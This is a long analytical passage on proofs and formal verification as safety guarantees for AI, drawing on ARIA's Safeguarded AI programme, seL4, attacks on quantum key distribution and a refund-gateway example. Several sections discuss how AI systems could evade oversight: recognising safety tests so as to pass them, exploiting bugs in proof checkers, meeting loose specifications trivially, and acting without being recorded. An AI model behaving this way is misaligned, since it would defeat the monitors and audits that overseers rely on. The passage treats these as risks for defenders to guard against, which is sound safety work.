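In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme she directs, Nora Ammann suggests certifying systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. An invented example shows what a proof about such a system involves.

Suppose an AI system drives a cart along a straight track that ends at a wall. The safety specification is that the cart never touches the wall. Every half second, a simple monitor decides whether the AI may keep control for the next half second. If not, a backup controller brakes until the cart stops. The AI may be a neural network that nobody understands, so the engineers prove nothing about it.

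In the world model, the motor can raise the cart's speed by at most 2 metres per second each second, and the brake lowers it by at least 4. Suppose the cart is moving at 3 metres per second. In the worst case, the AI accelerates for the whole half second. The cart then covers 1.75 metres and reaches 4 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 4² / (2 × 4), or 2 metres. So the monitor should leave the AI in control only if the wall is more than 3.75 metres away. In general, the condition is

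d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed, T the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration and b the weakest braking. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres, the monitor has to add that to the right-hand side and insist on a reading above 4 metres.

The proof has two steps. First, if the condition holds at one check, the backup can still stop the cart at the next check, whatever the AI does in between. Second, at that next check, either the condition holds again or the backup takes over in time. So a cart that starts with enough room never touches the wall, provided the following assumptions are true.

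| What the proof assumes | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The brake acts at once and is at least as strong as the model states | The floor is wet |
| The motor is no stronger than the model states | The track slopes downhill |
| The speed reading is exact and the distance reading is within 0.25 metres | Someone shines a laser into the sensor |
| The monitor finishes a check every half second | Other programs overload its computer |
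| The AI's commands reach the motor only through the monitor | A maintenance port provides a second route |
| The wall stays where it is | The "wall" is a parked lorry |

Suppose the floor is wet and the brake has only half its assumed strength. The AI accelerates from just over 3.75 metres from the wall, and the backup takes over with 2 metres left but needs 4 to stop the cart. The cart hits the wall at about 2.8 metres per second, although the proof contains no mistake. The engineers could measure the brake on a wet floor and put the lower figure into the formula. The monitor would then step in at 5.75 metres instead of 3.75, which would make the cart safer but slower.

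Measurement would not help with a person who steps onto the track. The cart could run them over without violating the specification, which covers only the wall.

This example is among the easiest of such problems, with two numbers to track and one kind of accident to prevent. Nobody knows how to write a comparable inequality for an AI system that answers questions or manages a company's email. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, though they cite theoretical proposals for both.

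### Proof as the only path

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both belong to the group behind the 2024 framework, made a much stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to control AI of human or greater ability, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check, even when they are very hard to find. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof that the program obeys certain rules, and build hardware that will not run anything without such a proof.

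Tegmark and Omohundro would also require proofs of safety for physical machines. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. To prevent this, the chips, DNA synthesizers and drones would each operate only with a proof of safety. The two expect that most programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A neural network would learn a skill, and other AI tools would translate what it had learned into ordinary code.

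Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that no other path exists. According to the theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find.

This is correct for a digital machine with known rules and a finite number of states, since one could in principle check every state. For a physical device, the inference can fail in both directions. A "model" in Gödel's sense is any mathematical structure that fits the axioms. If the axioms leave out a fact that keeps the device safe, there may be no proof of its safety. More seriously, a device that has been proved safe may violate one of the axioms in practice. The cart's crash on the wet floor did not contradict the proof, because the wet floor violated an axiom.

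The strong claim therefore depends on hardware that matches its description even under attack. Tegmark and Omohundro would fit chips with sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and other signs of tampering, and the chips would erase their cryptographic keys if they detected any. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. Their paper lists such a proof among its unsolved problems, along with bounding the error in describing a physical device as a computation. They do not claim that anyone has built such hardware.

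Tegmark and Omohundro mention existing products that protect secrets inside a chip, including Intel's SGX. Researchers had already extracted SGX's secret keys in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow, which exploited the way Intel's processors carried out instructions before checking that they were allowed. SGX didn't come with the kind of proof Tegmark and Omohundro want, but a proof based on the processor's official instruction manual would have missed the flaw.

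### Is the physical world too messy for proofs?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world cannot be achieved in the near future. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and he pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology, as scientists practise them, have no such rules. Their models are approximations, and using one also requires detailed measurements of the initial conditions. Proving a DNA sequence harmless might require simulating its effects on a human body over several years, but scientists have only recently simulated a very simple cell for a few minutes.

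Dickson used the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021 to show what formal methods achieve. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had proved nothing about the descent itself, or even about the transistors in the rover's computer. Dickson also asked how someone who buys a DNA synthesizer with a proof of safety could know that the proof describes the actual machine, which might have hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

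Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete rules for everyday conditions. In his view, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything outside extreme settings, such as near a black hole. Engineers use simpler models based on these theories, and some of their bridges have stood for centuries. Some proofs also don't require a simulation. For example, because energy is conserved, one can prove the farthest a weight on a spring will swing without calculating its path.

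He mainly argued that critics had misread the proposal. He wanted engineers to design systems whose safety they can prove, rather than verify existing ones. For example, a DNA synthesizer could refuse every sequence that an authority has not approved and digitally signed, so the machine would not need to predict whether a sequence is harmful.

The appeal to fundamental physics does not answer Dickson, because nobody can calculate a tyre's grip on a wet floor from the Standard Model. Engineers measure it instead, and their measurements cover only the conditions they tried. The comparison with bridges also fails, because design rules for bridges are written for engineers who want the bridge to stand, whereas a hostile AI could obey every rule while looking for a weakness the rules don't mention.

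Omohundro himself described an attack of this kind, called Rowhammer. A program that repeatedly reads the same cells of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. Each instruction is legal in the digital model of the chip, but the electrical charge in one cell disturbs the next. He concluded that engineers should also model the chip's electrical behaviour. That is sensible, but the new model would have to be complete too.

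The digital signature is a much better answer. It replaces a hopeless question about biology with a manageable one about whether a single machine ever runs without a valid signature. Engineers could prove that the software never allows this, and then work on protecting the circuits. The biological question passes to the people who approve the sequences, who have to answer it by judgement.

Dickson was also a little unfair to the 2024 framework in treating its aim as near certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, although a limit calculated from a wrong model can be as misleading as a proof based on that model. Dickson's objection is strong against the hope of proving an AI system harmless in general, but weak against proofs about one well-defined function of one machine, as long as somebody keeps inspecting the machine.

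### A verified kernel under attack

The best evidence that proofs can protect a real system comes from software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of programming error, including the memory errors that hackers most often exploit. Later proofs showed that the compiled machine code matches the C code and that the kernel can stop programs from changing or reading each other's data.

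These proofs have explicit limits. The first assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct. The proof that programs can't read each other's data leaves out timing, so information might still leak to a program through how long its own memory accesses take. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The proofs about seL4's code were still correct, but its developers had to add a protection for the affected processors.

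DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 and other verified software on vehicles in a programme called HACMS. In 2015, professional hackers spent six weeks attacking an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The engineers gave them access to one part of its onboard computer, which ran unverified software, but the hackers could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight controls. Ammann reports that verified components withstood sustained attacks on several real systems, including a manned helicopter.

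This is strong evidence, because the attackers started from inside the computer and the original software had been easy to break into. It also shows that engineers don't have to verify everything, since a verified kernel can confine unverified software. But the proofs concerned who could control the computer, not whether the helicopter would fly safely or resist jamming of its navigation signals.

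### When proofs become cheap

The main obstacle to repeating this success has been the amount of work required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British agency behind Ammann's programme, puts the effort for seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI is now making formal verification cheaper because it is good at searching through vast numbers of candidate proofs, which was the expensive part. Nobody has to trust the AI that found a proof, because a computer can check the proof itself, as with the computer-checked proofs of BB84.

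ARIA cites a 2025 test in which language models had to write code that provably met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Today's models would probably do much better.

When proofs are easy to produce, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. In mathematics this is often easy. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a mathematician can check a formal version against that sentence in minutes. But nobody has an agreed formal statement of "this AI system does no harm".

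Even a simple program's specification can leave out a necessary requirement. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A person would hardly write such a program by hand, but an AI that searches for anything the checker accepts could easily do so. An AI made a similar mistake when it generated an impossible protocol for the Lean proof of BB84.

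Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore also funds tools that help people write specifications, find odd cases and notice hidden assumptions. It also aims to compare a system's observations with its world model while the system runs. A tool that did this could warn that the cart is slowing down less than the model predicts, but only after someone has braked on the wet floor.

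The guarantee would also rest on the proof checker, because an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. ARIA lists a verified proof checker among the projects it would like to fund.

### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has committed £59m to Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple directed the programme, and its original plan, published in early 2024, was close to the guaranteed-safe framework. ARIA wanted to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do. An archived call on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* offered £18m to a non-profit to develop the machine learning.

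ARIA later cancelled that part. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, explains in the May 2026 thesis that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18m went to tools for modelling and proof instead. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It did so, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, because events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects only against AI whose owners agree to use one. First-round projects continue, including one in which the start-up HASH models drug companies' supply chains.

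The new focus suits formal methods well. ARIA limits it to "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending bits through wires. Engineers can describe a program's response to bits almost completely, which they can't do for a floor or a human body. ARIA argues that if they prove the program never leaves its specified behaviour, there is nothing left for an attacker to find.

That holds only within the scope ARIA has set. In a footnote to the call, ARIA excludes deception of staff, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, though it describes them all as real and consequential. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

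The £20m call is strict about assumptions. Applicants must state:

- which attackers they have in mind, and exactly which properties they will prove;
- whether the proof concerns the source code, the machine code or something in between;
- the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes to be correct, and any other assumptions that remain.

Teams also have to publish their specifications and proofs, and make clear what the proofs don't cover. They do not have to close physical side channels. One of ARIA's sample projects is a server for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The proof would cover how the server handles every possible message. It would assume that the cryptographic routines are correct, and leave out the operating system, the hardware and side channels. ARIA eventually wants proofs to extend down to the hardware, because attackers can still attack any layer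 below the verified one.

ARIA acknowledges that even with proofs, a specification may be incomplete, real attacks may fall outside the stated threats, and trusted parts may fail in use. So its call pairs the teams that build verified components with an independent team that attacks them. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers spend the next week trying to break the result, and everyone spends the last week reviewing it. One week is short for finding an unknown flaw, but the attackers can study the design and the proofs throughout the first six weeks.

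ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams and one attacking team. Its programme page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first cycle was due to begin in September 2026 and the programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the components perform. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive, and the new programme in effect tests whether AI can make the success of HACMS cheap enough to repeat widely.

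### What the plans promise for frontier models

In Ammann's thesis, frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, mainly write code and proofs that a checker can examine. Neural networks also appear as components, for example as controllers for a power grid. Ammann does not promise a proof that a frontier model is itself safe.

Proving directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be too hard. Ammann's alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate. In the classic version, the certificate is a function that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, falls at every step until the system comes to rest. Such a function is difficult to find but much easier to check. The result still holds only for the equations that describe the grid.

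Two of ARIA's sample projects deal with AI models more directly. In the first, everything a model produces must pass through a chain of checks before it reaches a user or a tool. The team would prove that no route bypasses the chain, but not that the checks recognize harmful output. In the second, an AI agent receives unforgeable permissions for particular files, tools and websites. The proof shows that the agent can't exceed its permissions even if an attacker already controls it. But an agent with permission to send email could still send a fraudulent message.

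Both guarantees would be useful, and seL4 suggests that both are achievable. Like the monitor on the cart, they limit what the AI can do without proving anything about how it thinks. They are also far narrower than the 2023 hope that nobody would run an AI system without a proof that it never lies, escapes or invents biological weapons.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that, on their route to that larger goal, an AI might need dangerous abilities before it could write down everything it knows as verifiable code. They place more hope in separate tools that would extract the knowledge from a trained network, but such tools could not yet do this when the two wrote their paper.

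Ammann's more modest plan also depends on the models to some extent. She lists how much they can help as an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Although a proof checker can reject a false proof from an uncooperative model, it would not detect an important danger that the model had left out of the specification it helped to write.

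## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared proofs in ordinary cryptography with the proofs that some people hoped to have about AI. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers. People called the scheme provably secure, although nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the proof didn't cover an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a text of her choice, which makes the scheme much easier to break. Some proofs also contain errors. Cryptographers published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and others broke it two years later and a mistake was found in a four-page proof in the original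 paper.

Muehlhauser concluded that a proof about an advanced AI system would increase confidence in its safety but could not make that safety certain, because the specification might omit something people care about or the reasoning might contain a mistake. He treats side channels as a gap in the formal requirements, but the history of QKD suggests they belong in a separate category. In the systems whose detectors Eve could blind, the definition of security was sound, but the description of the detectors was false. A world model for an AI system could be false in the same way, even if everyone agreed on the specification.

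Nobody seems to have used the attacks on QKD in particular to draw conclusions about guarantees for AI, so doing that here is an inference, and it works better for some lessons than others.

### Inputs outside the model

Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no general method can divide an angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. *Are Quantum Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2010), a blog post that also discusses QKD, points out that you can "attack" this correct theorem by putting two marks on the ruler. Eve did something similar when she sent bright light into a receiver that the proofs treated as a photon counter.

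Attackers have done the same to neural networks. A robustness certificate covers only images within a set distance of the original, and attackers who changed images by more than that distance got wrong labels with valid certificates. This lesson carries over without conditions because it is a matter of logic. As Zapatero and colleagues point out for QKD, a proof does not establish the security of a real system that doesn't meet its assumptions exactly. Such a system may still be secure.

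Some systems make it easier than others for an attacker to do something the proof's model leaves out. Alfassi and colleagues observe that QKD receivers almost always measure more kinds of light than the protocol uses, and nobody can list everything that light might do to a diode. A program, by contrast, receives only bits, and a proof can cover every possible sequence of them. If engineers prove that a payment program refuses every request above £50, the proof covers requests nobody has thought of, including any that a clever AI system invents. In this respect a guarantee about software can be better than one about a QKD receiver, but not when it concerns what happens outside the computer.

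### Readings that look normal

In the Singapore experiment, Alice and Bob measured an error rate of 5 to 6% whether or not Eve was eavesdropping, so this was no evidence either way. The error rate was still a good measure of ordinary noise, and it would have exposed an eavesdropper who stayed within the device model. It failed to expose Eve because she had a reason to hide and could control the error rate.

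Safety tests have the same weakness if an AI system can recognise them. Suppose a system does something harmful in 1% of its tasks. The chance that it passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a pass is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is lower than 1%. Now suppose the system recognises nine tests out of ten and does nothing harmful in those. Only the other 30 tests can expose the harmful behaviour, so its chance of passing rises to about 74%, and to 100% if it recognises every test.

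QKD also suggests a remedy. Alice and Bob choose which bits to compare after the photons have arrived, so Eve can't disturb the photons they will check less than the others. A company could likewise record everything its AI system does in real use, then pick 300 tasks at random and examine them. The system can't behave better on those tasks, because the company picks them only after the system has finished. If the system fails on 1% of tasks, the chance of finding no failures in the sample is again about 5%, even if the system recognises every staged test.

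This works only if the examiners recognise harm when they see it, and they see it only after it has happened. The record also has to be complete. Detector blinding made Bob lose exactly the signals that would have shown errors, and an AI agent could achieve the same effect if it could act without being recorded.

### Repairs that come with a proof

ID Quantique's collaborators proved their countermeasure to blinding secure, but only by assuming that a blinded detector responds equally at every efficiency setting. Similarly, the proof for the robustness certifier that Murray and two colleagues published in 2025 assumed that the network would run in exact arithmetic, and Murray later found false certificates.

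In both cases, someone found the error by testing the assumption on the real system. The lesson therefore carries over wherever the people who repair a system also choose its assumptions and nobody measures whether those assumptions hold. It applies less to repairs like decoy states, which are used to measure the quantity the proof needs.

Most repairs to AI models come without proof. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares them to defenses against memory errors in C and C++ programs, where decades of research had little success. The better solution was to use languages that rule out such errors, or to verify the code, which took enormous effort. Measurement-device-independent QKD made a similar change by removing the detectors from the trusted equipment instead of defending them. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably to confine a model with a verified monitor, so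 that the guarantee does not depend on how the model responds to an unusual prompt.

### Copies and updates

No two photodiodes are identical, and an eavesdropper can alter one with a laser after a laboratory has tested it. AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can copy a network's parameters exactly. A user can check that the installed file matches the tested one by comparing their hashes, a check that has no equivalent for photodiodes.

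Copies of a model with identical parameters can still behave differently. The accuracy of one network that Szász and colleagues altered depended on how many images it processed at once. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the documents it reads, any of which can change from day to day. AI developers therefore have to worry about each version and configuration, rather than each unit and its age as QKD engineers do.

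Updates can also help the defender. ID Quantique had to weaken its patch to suit the hardware it had already sold. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace the model for every user in a day, though it can't replace copies that people have already downloaded.

### The price of assuming less

In QKD, weaker assumptions usually mean a lower key rate. Device-independent QKD is the extreme case. *Assumptions in Quantum Cryptography* (2015) warns that comparing security proofs by their key rates alone can be misleading, because a proof with a high rate may assume more.

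The same warning applies to certified neural networks. A network's accuracy on unaltered images does not measure its robustness, and the share of images it labels with a certificate means little without the size of the image changes the certificate covers.

New designs can reduce the practical drawbacks of a security guarantee, however. Physics World's *Quantum hackers foiled for now* reported that early defences against bright light tended to make QKD too complicated to be practical. Measurement-device-independent QKD later protected against every attack on the detectors and still worked over hundreds of kilometres, and decoy states raised the key rate. Nobody yet knows how many of the present drawbacks of AI guarantees are unavoidable, so a poor result for today's certified networks is weak evidence about future ones.

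### What QKD had that AI lacks

QKD researchers agree on what a perfect key is, and ε measures how far a real key may fall short of it. There is no agreed definition of an AI system that does no harm. Writing for MIRI, Muehlhauser expected friendliness (MIRI's term for an AI system having good aims) to be much harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy. The lack of a definition is a serious obstacle to proving that a whole AI system is safe, but it hardly matters for a narrow property such as a spending limit, which people can define as precisely as ε.

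Physicists also understand lasers and photodiodes far better than anyone understands a trained neural network. Yet the device models in QKD were still wrong, which suggests that a model of a network's behaviour would have more gaps. Engineers can avoid relying on such a model by proving something that holds whatever the network does, as in the example of the cart and its backup brake. They then need an accurate model only of the brake, the motor and the monitor.

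The most important difference is that Eve is outside the equipment and has to find a way in, while a deceptive AI system would be inside from the start. Detector blinding is therefore a poor guide to deception by AI. A closer parallel is the memory attack on device-independent QKD, in which the device itself leaks old keys. One proposed defence was to isolate several devices from one another. For AI, the counterpart would be to limit what a system can remember between tasks and whom it can contact. Even this parallel understates the problem, because the malicious device only follows instructions from its manufacturer or Eve, whereas an AI system might devise a plan of its own.

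### What the proofs achieved

The successful attacks on QKD systems all exploited false assumptions about the equipment. Theorists have also found gaps in published security proofs, but no known attack depends on one.

The proofs also helped researchers locate weaknesses. The early proofs explicitly assumed that Alice's source emits single photons, and Eve can use photon-number splitting when it does not. After the blinding attacks, theorists could name the premise that had failed. Some repairs have also lasted. Decoy states have been in use for about twenty years, and no future discovery about detectors can break measurement-device-independent QKD.

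Testing alone could not have achieved this. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) notes that testing ordinary cryptographic devices for physical leaks can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none are left. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world in which advanced AI turns out to be safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. Similarly, a QKD link may have avoided a breach only by luck, so its owner cannot conclude from a clean record that it is secure.

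Muehlhauser went further and wrote that an advanced AI system would "definitely" not work unless its designers proved it correct, which is too strong as a general rule about security. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, has no proof of security and has held up for a quarter of a century. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that researchers found with an AI model, but it works only on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. However, people trust AES because experts have spent decades trying to break the same fixed design. An AI system that changes every few months can't build up such a record, so proofs about the parts that don't change are more valuable.

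### When a mathematical assumption fails

Mathematical assumptions can also be false. Two of the best-known assumptions in theoretical computer science were disproved in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved it only slightly. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method could lower the exponent 2. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places took about n³ steps, and the shortest-path hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent 3.

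Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the running-time exponents for these two problems to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm and verified the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about two large groups of points and a much smaller third group. For selected pairs of points from the large groups, the task is to count the points in the small group that are connected to both. Fast matrix multiplication does this for every pair, which takes at least n² steps. The new algorithm follows a method from 1982 but skips most of the calculations that the selected pairs don't need.

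The practical effect is tiny. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent would save about 1.6% of the steps, and the algorithm's overheads are so large that it would probably be slower than the textbook method. But many other results depended on the hypotheses. Researchers had shown that if certain problems had fast solutions, 3SUM would have one too, and they took this as evidence that those problems were hard. One example is finding three points on a straight line among n points in a plane. The theorem connecting this problem to 3SUM is still true, but it is no longer a reason to think the problem is hard, although nobody has found a faster method for it.

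The same thing happened to QKD when Eve blinded the detectors. The theorem was still valid, but it no longer supported the conclusion that the system was secure. A false assumption about a detector affects the products that contain it, and the manufacturer may be able to change them, whereas a false mathematical assumption undermines every result that relies on it at once.

Experts had good reasons to believe the hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, and they write that many people regarded the central problem about groups of points as one of the most reliably hard in the field. They also listed related hypotheses that were still standing, including one about whether any k of n numbers add up to zero, for k of 4 or more. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) refuted that hypothesis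 for every odd k. Its method for 3SUM itself takes about five pages and adapts a technique that other researchers had published in 2010 for a different purpose. The tools had existed for years without anyone combining them in the right way, so the failure of many capable people to solve a problem was weaker evidence that it was hard than it had seemed.

Everyday encryption does not rely on 3SUM, although Nogler, Sheffield and Xi (2026) explain in *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* that some researchers have hoped to build cryptography on problems of this kind. But AI has also weakened schemes meant for practical use. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standards competition. According to Leiden University (2026),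 where one of the researchers works, the attack exposed a weakness in one experimental design and did not affect the existing post-quantum standards. This is a good outcome because the attack came before anyone depended on HAWK.

These cases matter for AI safety because several proposed guarantees rely on cryptography. *Governable AI* (2025) describes an architecture that controls an AI system through cryptographic checks, and it proves that the system cannot break them unless it can attack the hardware physically. It calls the underlying cryptography unbreakable even for an AI system with "infinite intelligence", under certain assumptions. One is that two different inputs to a hash function never produce the same output, except with negligible probability. But a hash function turns inputs of any length into outputs of a fixed length, so many inputs must share an output. Cryptographers actually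 assume that nobody can find two such inputs in a reasonable time. Someone with unlimited computing power could find them, and could also work out a private key from the public one.

The guarantee therefore depends on a limit to the AI system's abilities, and it weakens as AI gets better at mathematics. QKD suggests a partial remedy. Alice and Bob authenticate their messages with tags that require a short shared secret but don't rely on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. An AI system's monitor could use such tags to authenticate the commands it sends to a motor or a payment system.

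### Practices for AI assurance

The failures in QKD suggest six practices for anyone who offers a guarantee about an AI system:

- publish every assumption;
- test each one on the real system;
- keep checking them in use;
- pay outsiders to attack the system;
- let the guarantee lapse when the system changes;
- word the claim as a conditional.

In an invented example of how they fit together, an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. A small program, the gateway, approves each payment. Engineers have proved that the gateway never approves more than £2,000 in one day, but they have proved nothing about the agent.

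| Assumption | Test before use | Check during use | The claim lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the gateway | Outsiders with the agent's permissions look for another route | Compare the bank statement with the gateway's log every day | The agent gets a new tool or account |
| The installed program is the one the engineers verified | Compare fingerprints of the two files | Repeat at every restart | Anyone changes the program |
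| The agent cannot change the gateway's clock | Outsiders try to start a new "day" early | Compare with an independent clock | The gateway moves to another computer |
| Nobody can forge the gateway's approval | Cryptographers review the signature scheme | Watch for newly published attacks | Someone weakens the scheme |

If each of the four assumptions has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 4%, however good the proof is. The shop would gain more from a better test of the weakest assumption than from a second proof. Comparing the bank statement with the log is especially useful because the statement shows all the money that left the account, whatever route it took.

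A published list is of little use if it is inaccurate. Symbolic Software (2026) found an example in a library of verified code for ML-KEM, one of the new post-quantum standards. A mistake in the formal specification meant it did not match the code. The proof tool should have caught this, but a configuration file made it accept that part unchecked, while the project's status page listed the part as verified. The mistake dated from the first version of the specification, in August 2024. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can list every unproved statement that a theorem depends on, and developers could publish that list instead of writing one by hand. The generated list would not include assumptions about hardware, and people would still have to read the specification. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that formal code can be as sloppy as any other, which has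 serious implications for plans to train advanced AI by rewarding formal proofs.

Outside attackers need access as well as independence. The teams that attacked Clavis2 and the unmanned helicopter had both, and ARIA's attackers should too. If attackers with both fail, that is much better evidence than a failure by people who saw only the finished product.

AI security experts already recommend several of these practices. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. The experts ranked specifications for thorough attack exercises second for cost-effectiveness. Their ten most important priorities included protocols for auditing AI companies and systems, formal verification of security properties, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents that includes continuous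 monitoring. They ranked protecting AI models inside secure hardware enclaves fourth in importance. Researchers broke one such product, Intel's SGX, in 2018, so the properties of an enclave are another assumption to test.

These rankings are expert opinion and do not show that the practices work. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells attack exercises and audits, and a fourth co-founded one that sells monitoring tools for AI agents. They disclose this, and RAND, the American research institute, had independent reviewers check for bias. Neither a published list of assumptions nor an expiry date appears by name among the top ten priorities, although the history of QKD strongly supports both.

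Expiry is the hardest practice to accept, because it means giving up a guarantee before anyone has shown that it is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this after their models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They saw no immediate threat, but they moved the replacement of their own encryption up from several years away to the first half of 2027, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported. For an AI system, any claim that depends on how the model behaves should expire when the model is updated. The refund gateway could keep its guarantee through an update, because the proof relies on no assumptions about the agent.

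The wording of the claim is easy to change. Bernstein (2018) says QKD is advertised mainly on the claim that the laws of physics guarantee its security. *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), a thesis, calls for precise, transparent claims whose assumptions connect to realistic conditions of use. By that standard, the shop should not advertise a "provably safe AI agent". It could accurately claim that the agent can't pay out more than £2,000 a day as long as the four assumptions hold, although the agent could still send £1,900 to the wrong people. The shop could also state when someone last tested each assumption.
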